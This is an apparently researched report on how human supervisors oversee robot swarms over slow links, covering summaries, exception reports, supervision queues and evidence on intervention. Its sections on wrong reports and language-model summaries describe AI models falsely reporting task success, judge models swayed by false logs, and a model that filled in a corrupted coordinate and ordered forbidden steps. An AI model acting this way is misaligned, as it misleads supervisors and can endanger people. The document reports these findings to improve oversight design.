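| High | Every robot's position and heading every half second | All 30 robots |

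At low bandwidth, the swarm was least well connected and people gave it the fewest commands. Neither measure differed significantly between medium and high bandwidth. Nunnally and colleagues conclude that a summary was enough for this task and that showing every robot did not help.

In the same study, people who gave more commands had better-connected swarms, although the instructions had warned that each command could break the swarm apart. These people often placed the goal near the swarm's centre, which drew the robots together. At low bandwidth, people probably gave fewer commands because they had to wait for enough robots to report before they could tell what the swarm was doing.

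The experiment supports using summaries to steer a swarm, but is weaker evidence that they are enough to supervise one. The published results cover connectivity and commands, but not how many targets people matched to the right region. No robots broke down, so nobody had to find a fault. The low-bandwidth display was both slow and incomplete, so the experiment cannot show how well people would manage with a good summary that arrived slowly.

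### What a summary saves and conceals

If each robot's position takes 32 bits, fifty positions take 1,600 bits per update. A summary might use 32 bits for the group's centre, 32 for its spread in two directions and 16 for the number of robots, or 80 bits in all. The summary stays the same size however many robots there are. The last two columns give the sending time over the 60 bit/s acoustic link described earlier.

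| Robots | All positions | Summary | Time to send all positions | Time to send summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 320 bits | 80 bits | 5 s | 1.3 s |
| 50 | 1,600 bits | 80 bits | 27 s | 1.3 s |
| 500 | 16,000 bits | 80 bits | 4 min 27 s | 1.3 s |

Calculating the summary takes good links within the swarm, which the medium level in the experiment by Nunnally and colleagues assumed.

Suppose one of the fifty robots gets stuck at the group's starting point while the others move on, spread around their own centre with a standard deviation of 10 m. After the others have moved 20 m, the stuck robot has shifted the group's calculated centre by only 0.4 m and raised the spread from 10 m to 10.3 m, which no supervisor would notice. After 100 m, the centre is 2 m off and the spread is about 17 m. The supervisor can now see that something has changed, but cannot tell from the spread whether one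 robot is stuck or the whole group has stretched out.

Adding the number and position of the robot farthest from the centre would take about 40 more bits, and the update would still be less than a tenth the size of the full list. But the farthest robot may be a scout that is working normally, so it would be more useful to identify any robot that has stopped moving with an unfinished order.

An average can also hide large differences in performance. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of 96 robots that recorded 9,834 task attempts. Robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their attempts, while robots 6 and 7 mostly failed. The fleet also had 30 faults, spread over 22 robots. A supervisor who saw only the overall success rate would not know which robots to repair.

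A display can give detail about individual robots without using video. In *Single-Operator Control of Multi-Robot Teams*, Elmaliah (2004) had people supervise small four-legged robots that either pushed a bar together or walked in a triangle. The usual display showed the robots' camera images side by side, which made it hard to see whether the robots were keeping together. Elmaliah added a simple diagram with one dot per robot. For the triangle, the diagram plotted each follower's angle and distance from the leader.

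With the diagram, people finished sooner and had fewer failures, and their results varied less from person to person. Nineteen people took part in the pushing task and 25 in the walking task. The diagram needed only a few numbers from each robot, far less data than a camera image, but it gave the supervisor useful detail that neither a group average nor the raw images gave directly.

### Regular reports or exceptions only

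Robots can report at set times or only when something important happens. If fifty robots each send a 100-byte report every minute, they need 667 bit/s in total. If each reports only when there is news, on average twice an hour, they need 22 bit/s, which would fit on the slow acoustic link.

Exception reports tend to arrive together. If smoke blinds all fifty robots at once, their reports total 40,000 bits, which take 11 minutes to send at 60 bit/s. The link is therefore most crowded when the supervisor most needs it, so the robots need to send urgent reports first or combine reports of the same problem.

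Petersen and von Stryk proposed a scheme for this in 2011. Software on each robot watches for events, including combinations of simpler ones. A low-battery event, for example, might require the voltage to stay below a limit for several seconds, so that one faulty reading does not cause an alarm. The software then gives each message a topic and one of three levels:

- Information covers normal events, such as finishing the search of a room.
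- A warning covers something unexpected but not critical, such as a task that is taking too long.
- An error covers a critical problem, such as a failed sensor.

They left out the "fatal" level that programmers normally use, because a program that has crashed cannot send a message to say so.

Robots can also send questions that let the supervisor veto an action, approve it or choose one from a list. The veto period can continue after the action starts, so the supervisor may be able to stop an action already under way.

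Policies determine which messages go out. A supervisor who trusts the robots can block all messages about progress but still require a warning when a robot is trying to move and has made no progress for a set time. The software can also change the policies as workload rises. If many questions are already waiting, it can hold back those that only give the supervisor a chance to veto, since the supervisor would probably not see them in time. Petersen and von Stryk suggest that new supervisors start with every message and then block the ones they don't need.

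With this scheme, robots can report problems the supervisor would not think to ask about. For example, an operator who watches the map and the ordinary camera may never notice that the heat sensor has failed. However, the scheme depends on designers having defined the right events. Petersen and von Stryk had not yet tested it with users.

Later simulations in *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) give some idea of how exception reporting might perform. Drones looked for fires, oil spills and road accidents. Each drone checked a picture every 16 m and reported it only if a small onboard model judged that it showed the incident. On a typical flight with three drones, the one with the longest route checked nearly 150 pictures.

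The drones located the incident in 244 of 255 missions. Of the 11 failures, five happened because no route passed near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but did not report it. A supervisor who received only the drones' reports could not have caught those six.

The drones also reported a median of 37 pictures per mission. The median share that showed the incident ranged from 57% for wildfires to 95% for oil spills. At 100 kilobytes each, 37 pictures would take about 8 minutes to send at 62.5 kbit/s. Sautenkov and colleagues suggest ranking the pictures and grouping neighbouring ones into a single report. They chose the reporting thresholds on the same maps they used for testing, so the error rates could be higher on other maps.

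### Filling a limited message

When a robot can't fit all its news into one message, it needs a way to compare the pieces. OCBC (Optimizing Communication under Bandwidth Constraints) estimates how much each piece would help the team. Marcotte, Wang and colleagues tested it in *Optimizing Multi-Robot Communication under Bandwidth Constraints*, using simulated robots that crossed an unknown grid with some blocked squares. Each robot could see only the squares next to it.

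For each observation it might send, a robot calculates

value = team's predicted reward with the observation − predicted reward without it.

A robot loses one point for each step it takes before reaching its goal, so the value of an observation is the number of steps it saves. The sender does not know exactly where its teammates are or what they have seen, so it samples many possible positions and maps and simulates what each teammate would do with and without the observation. It adds the observations with the highest average value to the message until the message is full or no remaining observation would help.

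For example, a blocked corridor might add six steps to a teammate's route, but the teammate has only a 50% chance of heading there. Reporting the corridor therefore saves an expected three steps. Reporting another observation would certainly save one step. If the robot can send only one of the two, it reports the blocked corridor.

In tests with five robots, Marcotte and colleagues obtained about 55% of the benefit of sharing everything while sending less than 1% of the observations. In another test, the whole team could send only four observations per time step. Teams of two did almost as well as with unlimited sharing, but the benefit fell as the team grew to ten, because a robot with an important observation might have to wait several steps to send it. The tests excluded maps where sharing made no difference, so the average benefit over all maps would be smaller.

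OCBC values each observation separately, so it may reject two that are useful only together. *Constrained Bandwidth Observation Sharing for Multi-Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2024) still described it as the state of the art. But OCBC sends observations to other robots, whose next moves the sender can simulate because they all plan in the same way. A supervisor's next decision is much harder to predict. Applying OCBC to supervision would require a list of decisions the supervisor might make, such as redirecting a robot or ending the search, and an estimate of how each report could change them.

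A simpler approach is to select robots instead of observations. In *Distributed Knowledge Leader Selection for Multi-Robot Environmental Sampling Under Bandwidth Constraints*, only a selected subset of the robots sends data to the human when the link cannot carry data from all of them. This keeps some detail about individual robots, but the human can miss a fault on a robot outside the subset.

### Compressed maps

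Robots can make maps much smaller if they keep only what the receiver needs. *Collaborative Exploration with a Marsupial Ground-Aerial Robot Team through Task-Driven Map Compression* (Zacharia, Dharmadhikari and Alexis, 2025) describes a walking robot that carried a drone and released it where flying would be more useful. A neural network on each robot turned every laser scan into 256 numbers, which the other robot used to rebuild a map of free and occupied space in 20 cm cubes.

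| What one robot sends | Data rate |
|---|---|
| Every raw scan, ten times a second | 3,375 kB/s |
| Raw scans only after enough movement | 58.4 kB/s |
| Every compressed scan, ten times a second | 10 kB/s |
| Compressed scans only after enough movement | 0.173 kB/s |

At the lowest rate, about 1.4 kbit/s per robot, a 62.5 kbit/s acoustic modem could carry maps from about 45 robots. In a ten-minute test in a university building, the two robots sent 0.187 and 0.276 kB/s.

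Zacharia and colleagues measured error by comparing the cubes in maps built from original and compressed scans. The maps matched best when each scan was compressed to 256 numbers for the drone and 512 for the walking robot, and using more numbers did not help. The network is designed to drop details that do not affect the map of free space. A robot can plan a route with the resulting map, but a supervisor could not use it to recognise a hand under rubble.

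Psomiadis, Pedram and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Aware Iterative Map Compression for Online Path-Planning*, cut the data sent between simulated robots by 98% with little change in the quality of the planned routes. This result gives little indication of what a person would miss with so much less data. The drones in *AVERY* (2025) save data by using one stream for general awareness and a more detailed one for when an operator has to pick out specific victims or hazards.

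### What a supervisor can infer from silence

Silence is more informative when robots check in regularly or have a reporting deadline, but a missing message may still mean that the robot has broken down, that it is working but its signal is jammed or blocked by thick rock, or that the link lost the message.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a robot has broken down and a 5% chance that it is healthy but completely cut off. Otherwise its link works but loses 20% of messages at random. After k missed check-ins, the chance that it has broken down is

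0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05 + 0.94 × 0.2^k).

| Missed check-ins | Broken down | Healthy but cut off | Healthy, messages lost by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 20% | 76% |
| 3 | 15% | 74% | 11% |
| 5 | 17% | 83% | Less than 1% |

When a robot goes silent, a supervisor who waits can soon rule out messages lost by chance, but can't easily tell whether the robot is broken or cut off without other evidence. If five neighbouring robots go silent together, jamming or a failed relay is much more likely than five separate breakdowns, although a flood or an explosion could also disable them all. If only one goes silent, its neighbours may still be able to hear it over a short-range radio, and they can tell the supervisor using a single bit of their own reports.

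A robot's last report can also help explain why it has gone silent. A robot that had 3% of its battery left has probably run out of power, and one that was about to turn into a side tunnel has probably lost its signal.

The supervisor's console can also estimate where a silent robot would be if it were still working. Robots running OCBC do this for their teammates. Each keeps 50 guesses about a teammate's position and map, and moves every guess forward as the teammate would move. The guesses spread out over time, but they show where to look first and where contact might return. Because the guesses are for a robot that is still moving, the search for a broken robot should start at its last known position.

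### Reports that are wrong

A robot's report can be incomplete or wrong even when it arrives on time. One of Elmaliah's robots could get stuck by a back leg that its camera could not see, so it could not report the cause. In *From Language to Action* (2026), language models controlling a simulated robot sometimes reported success after the task had failed.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) measured how well 13 AI models could judge from recordings whether a robot had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best model had a balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, of 0.77. Guessing would give 0.5. When success depended on close contact between parts, as in assembly, no model scored above 0.60. Newer models may do better, but a supervisor relying on these could miss failures, because they tended to judge that the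 robot had succeeded when the evidence was unclear.

Even a fairly accurate detector can give a supervisor a lot to check. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts fail and the detector correctly identifies 77% of both successes and failures. It flags about eight of the failures, misses about two and raises about 21 false alarms. Biasing the detector towards reporting success would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more failures.

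Some reports are true but cover less than the supervisor thinks. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (2026) describes a simulated fleet in which software replanned a mission with fewer robots and later reported that they had arrived, but the report covered only those robots. The paper recommends stating which requirements each success report covers. For fifty robots, a 50-bit list with one bit per robot would show exactly which ones had arrived.

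If software compares reports with pictures, it should judge the pictures first. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, showed three AI models clips of a robot losing progress, along with a line of text that falsely reported progress. The false report changed correct verdicts to wrong ones 10 to 35 percentage points more often than a neutral line did. Warning GPT-6.1 Sol that the text might be inaccurate cut the changed verdicts from 32 to 1 out of 91. With the warning, however, the models also gained less from correct text.

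An enemy who controls a robot may make it send false messages. A secret code can prove which robot sent a message, but not that the message is true. *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) has teammates check any claim that matters to the mission while unaffected robots keep working. This method prevented false claims from disrupting a whole fleet, but it has not yet been tested with real robots and limited communication.

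On a thin link, the supervisor can use cheaper checks first.

| Check | Extra data | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Could the robot have travelled that far since its last report? | None | A false position within reach |
| Does its battery use fit the work it reports? | None | Work done in the wrong place |
| Does a neighbour measure the same distance to it? | About 2 bytes | Two compromised robots that agree |
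| Does a small picture support the claim? | About 5 kilobytes | An old or altered picture |

A robot with a top speed of 0.7 m/s can move at most 42 m in a minute. If it reports two positions 100 m apart within a minute, at least one of them is wrong. A 5-kilobyte picture takes less than a second to send at 62.5 kbit/s but 11 minutes at 60 bit/s, so on the slowest links a measurement from a neighbouring robot may be the best available check. Checking with two robots that run the same software adds less protection than it seems to, because both may make the same mistake.

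### Summaries written by language models

Language models can turn many robots' reports into a short text. The robots in *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026) write summaries of hazards, possible victims and progress for their supervisors. These summaries save reading time, but not necessarily bandwidth. A summary of 200 ordinary characters takes 1,600 bits, as many as the positions of all fifty robots take in the earlier example.

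If a robot uses a model to summarise its data before sending them, it saves bandwidth, but the supervisor cannot check the summary against the original. *AgentComm* (2026) uses language models to shorten messages in this way and identifies three stages at which information can be lost. If the model runs on the supervisor's console instead, the full reports still have to cross the link, but the supervisor can look at them whenever the summary seems doubtful.

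More robots can make the model less reliable. In *HMCF* (2025), which uses GPT-4o, the model began to generate false information as the number of robots and messages grew. *HMCF* therefore gives each robot's model only the messages addressed to that robot. This remedy is harder to apply to a model that summarises the whole team, because it needs everyone's messages as input.

*A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (2026) warns that errors become more serious when events arrive out of order and nobody has seen all of them. A slow link creates both conditions. If a robot reports a leak at 10:05 and an older all-clear message arrives at 10:07, a carelessly written summary could leave out the leak.

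Missing data can also cause errors. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) describes simulated missions in which a language model directed a drone and a rover. When a coordinate arrived corrupted, the model guessed a position from the surrounding text and sent the rover there. Without separate software to enforce the rules, the model ordered a step that the rules forbade in all eight missions with deliberate faults, and robots moved in six of them. The model made these errors while giving orders, but a model that filled gaps this way when writing summaries could give a supervisor a position that no robot reported.

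Ordinary software can handle the parts of a summary that have exact answers, such as counts, positions and times of last contact. Sautenkov and colleagues took this approach in route planning after a model in an early version changed the scale of the coordinates without warning. The language model could then explain what the figures mean and link each statement to the reports behind it. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) tested whether people could identify a robot's failures from a written account of what it had done. A similar test for a whole team should also count the faults the account leaves out.

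### An experiment on how much detail is enough

Existing experiments mostly test either how well people steer a group of working robots or how well software detects faults. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to have people steer the group and detect faults at the same time. Each participant could supervise the same simulated search with four displays: a group summary, a summary with exceptions, the position and status of every robot, and all of this with pictures.

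Experiments should test each display over both a fast link and a slow one. On the fast link, all the data arrive on time, so if supervisors do worse with more data, the cause is overload. Any further drop in their performance on the slow link comes from waiting for the data. Testing teams of 10, 50 and 200 robots would show whether the best display changes with team size.

The researchers should measure targets found, faults noticed, the time taken to notice them, false alarms and workload. They should also decide in advance how much worse a summary can be and still be good enough. If 25 people each try every display, a difference must be at least about 0.6 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 90 people.

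In an experiment comparing supervisors who see each robot's data with supervisors who see summaries and exceptions, the choice of faults would matter most. Some robots should get stuck, lose contact or wrongly report success, because exception software can be built to look for these faults. At least one fault should be one the software does not recognise, such as a robot that keeps moving and reporting but searches the same room repeatedly. If only the supervisors with individual data notice this fault, that data is worth some of the link's bandwidth. If neither group notices it, designers would do better to use the bandwidth for something else.

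## Whether human intervention improves the mission

Better information helps only if the supervisor can do something useful with it. An intervention is an action by the supervisor that changes what a robot does. Some interventions are meant to improve results, for example by sending a robot to a more promising tunnel, and others to prevent harm, for example by stopping a robot before it hits somebody.

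Evidence about mission results does not establish whether a supervisor can prevent harm. A supervisor might add nothing to the score in a hundred missions and then prevent a serious accident in the next. Another supervisor might raise the score by driving robots through places where they are more likely to fall.

Serious harm is also rare, which makes it hard to measure. Suppose robots working alone cause an accident in 1% of missions and a supervisor would halve that rate. Researchers would need about 4,700 missions with a supervisor and 4,700 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they ran only six of each, there would be a 91% chance of no accidents.

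Preventing harm also leaves less time to act. A stop command works only if

time for the warning to arrive + time to decide + time for the command to arrive + time to stop < time until the harm.

A robot walking at 0.7 m/s reaches a ledge 7 m away in 10 seconds. If messages take 3 seconds each way, the supervisor has less than 4 seconds to notice and react. If they take 5 seconds each way, the supervisor can't prevent the fall. An order to search a different tunnel, by contrast, is usually still useful if it arrives a minute late.

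### Sixteen missions on real robots

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022; published in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* in 2025) provides the most direct evidence on results. The study ran 16 missions, totaling ten hours, with robots from CSIRO Data61, which tied with CERBERUS on points in the Subterranean Challenge final.

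Four of these were one-hour cave runs that the team had recorded earlier, each with an operator. The operators drove robots by hand for a total of less than nine minutes over the four hours, which suggested that the robots might manage alone.

The other twelve missions tested whether human intervention helped. In each, three or four ground robots spent half an hour searching an outdoor site for 16 objects. Two expert operators took part over three days, with a new layout each day. Each operator first ran the course with full freedom to intervene. In the second run, the robots worked alone, and the operator could only decide which of their finds to submit.

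| Six missions of each kind | Operator could intervene | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects scored, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to first find | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from a find to the operator looking at it | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from looking at it to scoring | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
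| Safety events, such as falls | 2 | 3 |

With an operator, the robots scored 11% more objects and covered 11% more ground, but the gain in objects was not consistent across the six pairs of missions. Two pairs tied, at 15 and 16 objects, so all nine extra objects came from the other four. Even if the operators won all four, a result that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. Robinson and colleagues report no significance tests for the mission results.

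Much of the gap in coverage may come from one obstacle that narrowed a passage. It held up the robots when they were alone, but the operator got them past it in the matching run. Final coverage was about equal in most of the other pairs of runs.

Operators could also correct the position of a find in the runs where they could intervene, but not when the robots worked alone. One operator said such a correction earned a point, so part of the difference in scores came from better reporting. The autonomous runs may have benefited from coming second, because the operator had already seen the course and the objects. That could also explain why operators dealt with finds faster in those runs, though they also had less to do.

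How much the operators intervened depends on what counts as intervention. They drove robots by hand for only about two minutes per mission, but robots spent 70% of the time in "directed autonomy", in which the operator influences the robots' tasks and the robots work out the details. In *Multi-modal User Interface for Multi-robot Control in Underground Environments*, Chen, O’Brien and colleagues explain that the robots bid for tasks according to expected reward and cost, and the operator can mark a region as high or low priority. Robots always do a higher-priority task first, however small its reward. A single mark on the map can therefore change many later decisions, without the continuous connection that remote driving needs.

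The operators were unsure how much they had helped. They reported significantly more mental demand, time pressure and effort when they could intervene, but did not rate their performance significantly better. After watching the robots work alone, one of the two concluded that operators should "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". The other thought that intervening would have earned two more points in one of the autonomous missions. Both had about 100 hours of experience with the system, so less experienced operators might have helped less or done more harm.

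The experiment provides very little evidence about whether operators prevent harm. Safety pilots with emergency stops followed the robots in both conditions, so people nearby could halt even the "autonomous" robots. If both conditions were equally safe, two or fewer of the five safety events would occur in the operator-led missions half the time by chance. In one operator-led mission, a pilot rather than the operator stopped a robot on a steep ramp. One operator reported not having to concentrate much on safety because the pilots were there.

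### Five interventions in MARBLE's final run

Team MARBLE's log of its hour in the 2021 final shows the benefits and drawbacks of individual interventions. The supervisor launched the four robots by remote control, taking 35 to 75 seconds for each, and also took over a robot five times. The only other orders to robots were to drop two radio beacons and, three times, to return home.

| Start | Time spent driving | Aim | Result |
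|---|---|---|---|
| 3:02 | 4 min | Take a legged robot through a narrow cave passage | Reached new ground, 2 points |
| 21:54 | 9 min 58 s | Take a legged robot through fog in a tunnel | Reached new ground, 6 points |
| 35:04 | 24 s | Keep a wheeled robot from leaving the course | Succeeded, no points |
| 39:24 | 3 min 20 s | Walk a legged robot down stairs | Failed because the link kept dropping |
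| 49:40 | 21 s | Keep the other wheeled robot from leaving the course | Succeeded, no points |

*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* says twice in its text that the fog intervention led to six points, but its table swaps that figure with the two points from the other intervention. This report follows the text. Together, the two interventions took 14 minutes and led to eight of the team's 18 points. The real gain could be smaller, because the robots might have found other objects if the supervisor had left them alone.

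The five interventions took 18 minutes in total, or 30% of the hour. During that time, the supervisor had less attention for the other robots. The robot that slipped on a rock fell 22 seconds after the supervisor started driving its teammate towards the stairs. The supervisor was busy when it fell, but might not have been able to prevent the fall anyway.

In *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, Biggie and Heckman found that the robots had not entered the cave passage and the fog on their own because of cautious settings, not a lack of ability. The planning software required so much space around the robot that it would not plan a route into the passage. It could plan a route through the fog, but its estimate of how much new space the robot would see there was too low to make the trip worthwhile.

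The supervisor knew that narrow cave passages often open into larger spaces. By the time of the fog intervention, the team's map had stopped growing, and the robot had little left to explore elsewhere. Losing the robot would not have ended the mission, so the risk was reasonable. Biggie and Heckman argue that robots should learn to make such judgments and adjust their own settings.

These interventions improved the result by overriding safety margins the team had set to protect the robots. That was sensible in a contest, where the likely harm was a damaged robot. In a building with injured people on the floor, the same decision could raise the score but also put those people in more danger.

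Biggie and Heckman also compared the final with a simulated run in which nobody intervened. The simulated robots explored about as much of the urban section but much less of the tunnel and cave. This result fits their account of the two interventions. However, the comparison is between one simulated run and one real one, and differences between simulated and real robots other than the interventions may also have affected the result.

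The supervisor also helped without changing what any robot did. Seven of MARBLE's 18 points depended on the supervisor spotting an object in the video or correcting its position. Of CERBERUS's 23 points, one came from an object the supervisor found in the video and two from objects whose type the supervisor corrected. A team could keep this benefit without letting anyone steer a robot.

### Why the supervisors intervened so rarely

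Capable robots are part of the explanation. In CSIRO Data61's tied missions, the robots found as many objects alone as with an operator, and on the last course they found all 16 about four minutes sooner alone. But the narrow gap there and the fog in MARBLE's run show that even robots that mostly do well can need help. Other robots, such as those in the Swiss quarry, needed far more help.

Supervisors may also be too busy to intervene. Tranzatto and colleagues report that operator errors made up a significant share of CERBERUS's mistakes in the first two contest events, when one person worked at several computers and told each robot where to go and how to get there. For the final, the team put the controls on one computer and had the operator assign areas for the robots to explore on their own.

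This reduced the work but did not remove the bottleneck. Whenever the supervisor switched to another robot, its map or sensor data had to arrive over the shared link before the supervisor could choose a new goal for it, which could take several seconds. Tranzatto and colleagues call this switching the supervisor's main limitation. Together with checking finds, it overloaded the supervisor.

MARBLE had also tried to reduce the supervisor's workload. Riley and Frew had developed its mission-management software, and the supervisor's screen merged reports of the same kind of object within 3 m of each other. Repeated finds appeared in grey and new ones flashed. The supervisor was still too busy to notice three objects. In the CSIRO Data61 missions, one operator said that driving a robot by hand left no attention for anything else. If two robots needed driving at once, the operator had to choose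 between them.

A poor link can prevent an intervention even when the supervisor has time and knows what to do. This happened to MARBLE on the stairs. CERBERUS's ANYmal 1 got stuck out of contact and stayed there, while the supervisor freed ANYmal 4 from a similar position within radio range. This comparison is close to a natural experiment, but it has only one robot in each condition.

MARBLE's robots were connected over most of the area they explored, so the link does not explain most of the team's restraint. It explains even less in the experiment by Robinson and colleagues, whose operators intervened little despite a good connection through radio relays placed around the course beforehand. Capable robots and limited attention are more likely explanations there. The same operators might have helped much less, or not at all, over a link that kept failing.

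### Intervening too much or too late

Intervening can make things worse. In a cave run before the experiment, CSIRO Data61's operators did not trust the robots' software, so they took control and ended up rolling robots over and damaging them. Another operator admitted that a bad mood after technical trouble made them want to intervene more, though the course was also harder that day.

*I call shotgun!*, an older study of more than 100 novices using a single search robot, found that people did best when they concentrated on the search and gave the robot only occasional directions. Experiments by Perkins and colleagues in 2025 suggest the same for teams, since supervisors who misjudged what robots could do could handle fewer of them. These experiments measured fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, and not the harm done by needless interventions. Recent evidence of that harm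 from real missions is scarce.

The opposite mistake is to step in when little time is left. One CSIRO Data61 operator noticed a whole branch of the course only towards the end of a run. In another mission, the operator spotted an open door late and spent roughly the last five minutes getting a robot through it. Chen and colleagues' interface gave a spoken alert when a robot was in an error state, but one operator said the only way to find out about a motor fault was to check the robot and see that it had not moved.

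Waiting briefly before helping a stuck robot can be better when only time is at stake. Suppose seven out of ten stuck robots free themselves within a minute, and each rescue takes the supervisor 30 seconds. Helping all ten immediately takes five minutes of the supervisor's time. Waiting a minute first reduces this to a minute and a half, but the other three robots stay stuck for a minute longer.

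Waiting to intervene would be dangerous if a robot were moving towards a person. A supervisor who has learned to leave robots alone therefore needs a separate rule for possible harm, with its own alarm and a stop command that takes priority over other traffic. Where the link is too slow to deliver that command in time, the robot has to stop itself.

### A trial of attention, links and autonomy

Researchers could separate the explanations by testing all eight combinations of three conditions: whether the supervisor may intervene, whether the link is good or poor, and whether somebody else checks the finds. A software assistant such as the one in *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) could also take over some of the supervisor's other work.

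If the robots are capable enough on their own, letting supervisors intervene should make little difference, even with a good link and a helper. If supervisors are too busy, adding a helper should increase useful interventions. If the link is the problem, a better link should increase useful interventions even without a helper.

The trial would need at least a dozen operators, a random order of conditions and a layout that each operator had not seen before. The same rules for correcting finds should apply throughout. Robinson and colleagues' operators scored an average of 1.5 more objects per mission than the robots alone. If that difference varied between pairs of missions with a standard deviation of two objects, about 16 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing whether the benefit changes with the link or the workload would take more pairs.

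Observers should also record every time a robot needed help, even if nobody intervened. If they count only interventions, they cannot tell a robot that needed no help from one whose supervisor never knew it was in trouble. For each case, they could note whether the information reached the supervisor, whether the supervisor was free to act, and whether a command could have reached the robot in time.

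Testing whether the supervisor can prevent harm requires a separate experiment with staged dangers, such as a dummy moving into a robot's path. Safety pilots would still be present but act only at the last moment, and the supervisor would have to send the stop command before they did. Researchers could repeat the test with delays of 0, 3 and 10 seconds and also count unnecessary stops. If the supervisor stopped the robot in time in all 20 trials at one delay, the true failure rate at that delay could still be as high as 14%.

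## Sharing supervisors across many robots

A supervisor who is busy with one robot may be too late to help another, so a large fleet needs several supervisors. Each can look after a fixed group of robots, or they can form a pool in which whoever is free answers the next robot that calls for help.

A supervisor with a fixed group of robots already knows where each one has been, what it was doing and which faults it has had. Fixed groups also make it clear who is responsible for each robot, including one that is in trouble but hasn't called for help. A pool of supervisors who only answer calls could overlook that robot.

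People who share robots can also interfere with one another. *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which operators did better with their own robots than with a shared set, because two people could give a shared robot conflicting goals. A call queue avoids this if it assigns each robot to one person at a time.

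The main argument for pooling supervisors is that robots wait less. When each supervisor has a fixed group of robots, a robot may have to wait for its own supervisor while another is idle.

### A queueing example

Suppose 100 robots each call a supervisor once an hour on average, and each call takes three minutes on average. The robots call at random and independently of one another, call lengths follow an exponential distribution, and supervisors answer calls in order of arrival. The calls add up to an average of 300 minutes of work an hour. Eight supervisors have 480 minutes between them, so each is busy 62.5% of the time.

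With fixed groups, each supervisor has 12 or 13 robots. If u is the fraction of time a supervisor is busy, queueing theory gives

average wait = average call length × u / (1 − u).

That is 3 × 0.625 / 0.375, or 5 minutes.

If c supervisors form a pool, a robot waits only when all of them are busy. If P is the chance of that,

average wait = P × average call length / (c × (1 − u)).

The Erlang C formula, which telephone engineers use to plan exchanges, gives P as about 17% here. The average wait is therefore 0.17 × 3 / 3 minutes, or about 10 seconds.

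This comparison assumes that a supervisor who doesn't know the robot can help it as quickly as one who does. The table shows how the results change if unfamiliarity makes calls longer.

| Arrangement | Average call | Average wait | Total time until the robot has been helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 3 min | 5 min | 8 min |
| Pool | 3 min | 10 s | 3 min 10 s |
| Pool | 4 min | 1 min 36 s | 5 min 36 s |
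| Pool | 4 min 30 s | 7 min 16 s | 11 min 46 s |
| Pool | 5 min | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

The pool is still faster if each call takes an extra minute, but not if it takes an extra minute and a half. At five minutes per call, the robots need 500 minutes of help an hour, but eight people can give only 480.

Each robot could call its own supervisor first and, if that person is busy, anyone who is free. This mixed arrangement keeps some of the familiarity. With three-minute calls, 37.5% of robots would reach their own supervisor at once, and the average wait would still be about 10 seconds.

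### When many robots call at once

The 10-second average depends on the robots calling independently. Suppose a power cut makes 30 of them call at the same moment, when all eight supervisors are free. Eight robots get help immediately. After that, a supervisor becomes free every 3/8 of a minute on average, so the last robot waits

(30 − 8) × 3/8 = 8.25 minutes.

If all 100 robots called at once, the last would wait more than 34 minutes. If the robots called independently, 30 calls in one minute would practically never happen, so a company that planned its staffing from ordinary days would not prepare for it. But a power cut, a network failure or a faulty software update can cause that many.

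A lasting problem is worse than a single burst of calls. Eight supervisors can answer 160 three-minute calls an hour. If every robot starts calling twice an hour, 200 calls come in, and the backlog grows by 40 calls an hour until somebody removes the cause or takes robots out of service.

A shared pool of supervisors handles a local surge better than fixed groups do. If 12 robots in the same fixed group call at once, the last waits 33 minutes for its supervisor, compared with a minute and a half in an otherwise idle pool. But a surge in a pool also delays robots elsewhere, because they have to join the same queue. Managers can limit this by reserving a few supervisors for the rest of the fleet.

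Congestion on the link adds to the wait. If each supervisor needs live video at 1 Mbit/s and the link carries 5 Mbit/s, only five of the eight supervisors can work at once, and the last of the 30 robots waits 15 minutes.

The order of transmission also affects how long robots wait. Suppose each of the 30 robots sends a 100-kilobyte picture with its call over a shared 62.5 kbit/s link. If the link divides its capacity equally, all the pictures arrive together after 6.4 minutes, and no supervisor can start before then. The last robot waits nearly 15 minutes. If the robots send their pictures one after another, the first picture arrives in 13 seconds and the last robot waits about 9 minutes.

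Hiring enough people for a surge is expensive. The pool would need 26 supervisors instead of eight to answer the last of the 30 robots within 30 seconds. Reducing the work may be cheaper. If half of the robots could solve the problem themselves, eight supervisors would reach the last of the other 15 in under three minutes. Cutting each call to one minute would have about the same effect.

### The value of spare capacity

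The eight supervisors in the example are free 37.5% of the time, and this spare time keeps waits short. With six supervisors, the average wait on a normal day rises from 10 seconds to 1 minute 46 seconds, and with five, the queue keeps growing.

*Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) studied spare capacity with 48 people who supervised simulated robots searching buildings for bombs. Sixteen worked alone and 32 worked in pairs. Some participants had only six bomb-sniffing robots, while others also had eight mine-sweepers. Each pair shared all its robots and could communicate by text chat. If both people commanded the same robot, it followed the later order.

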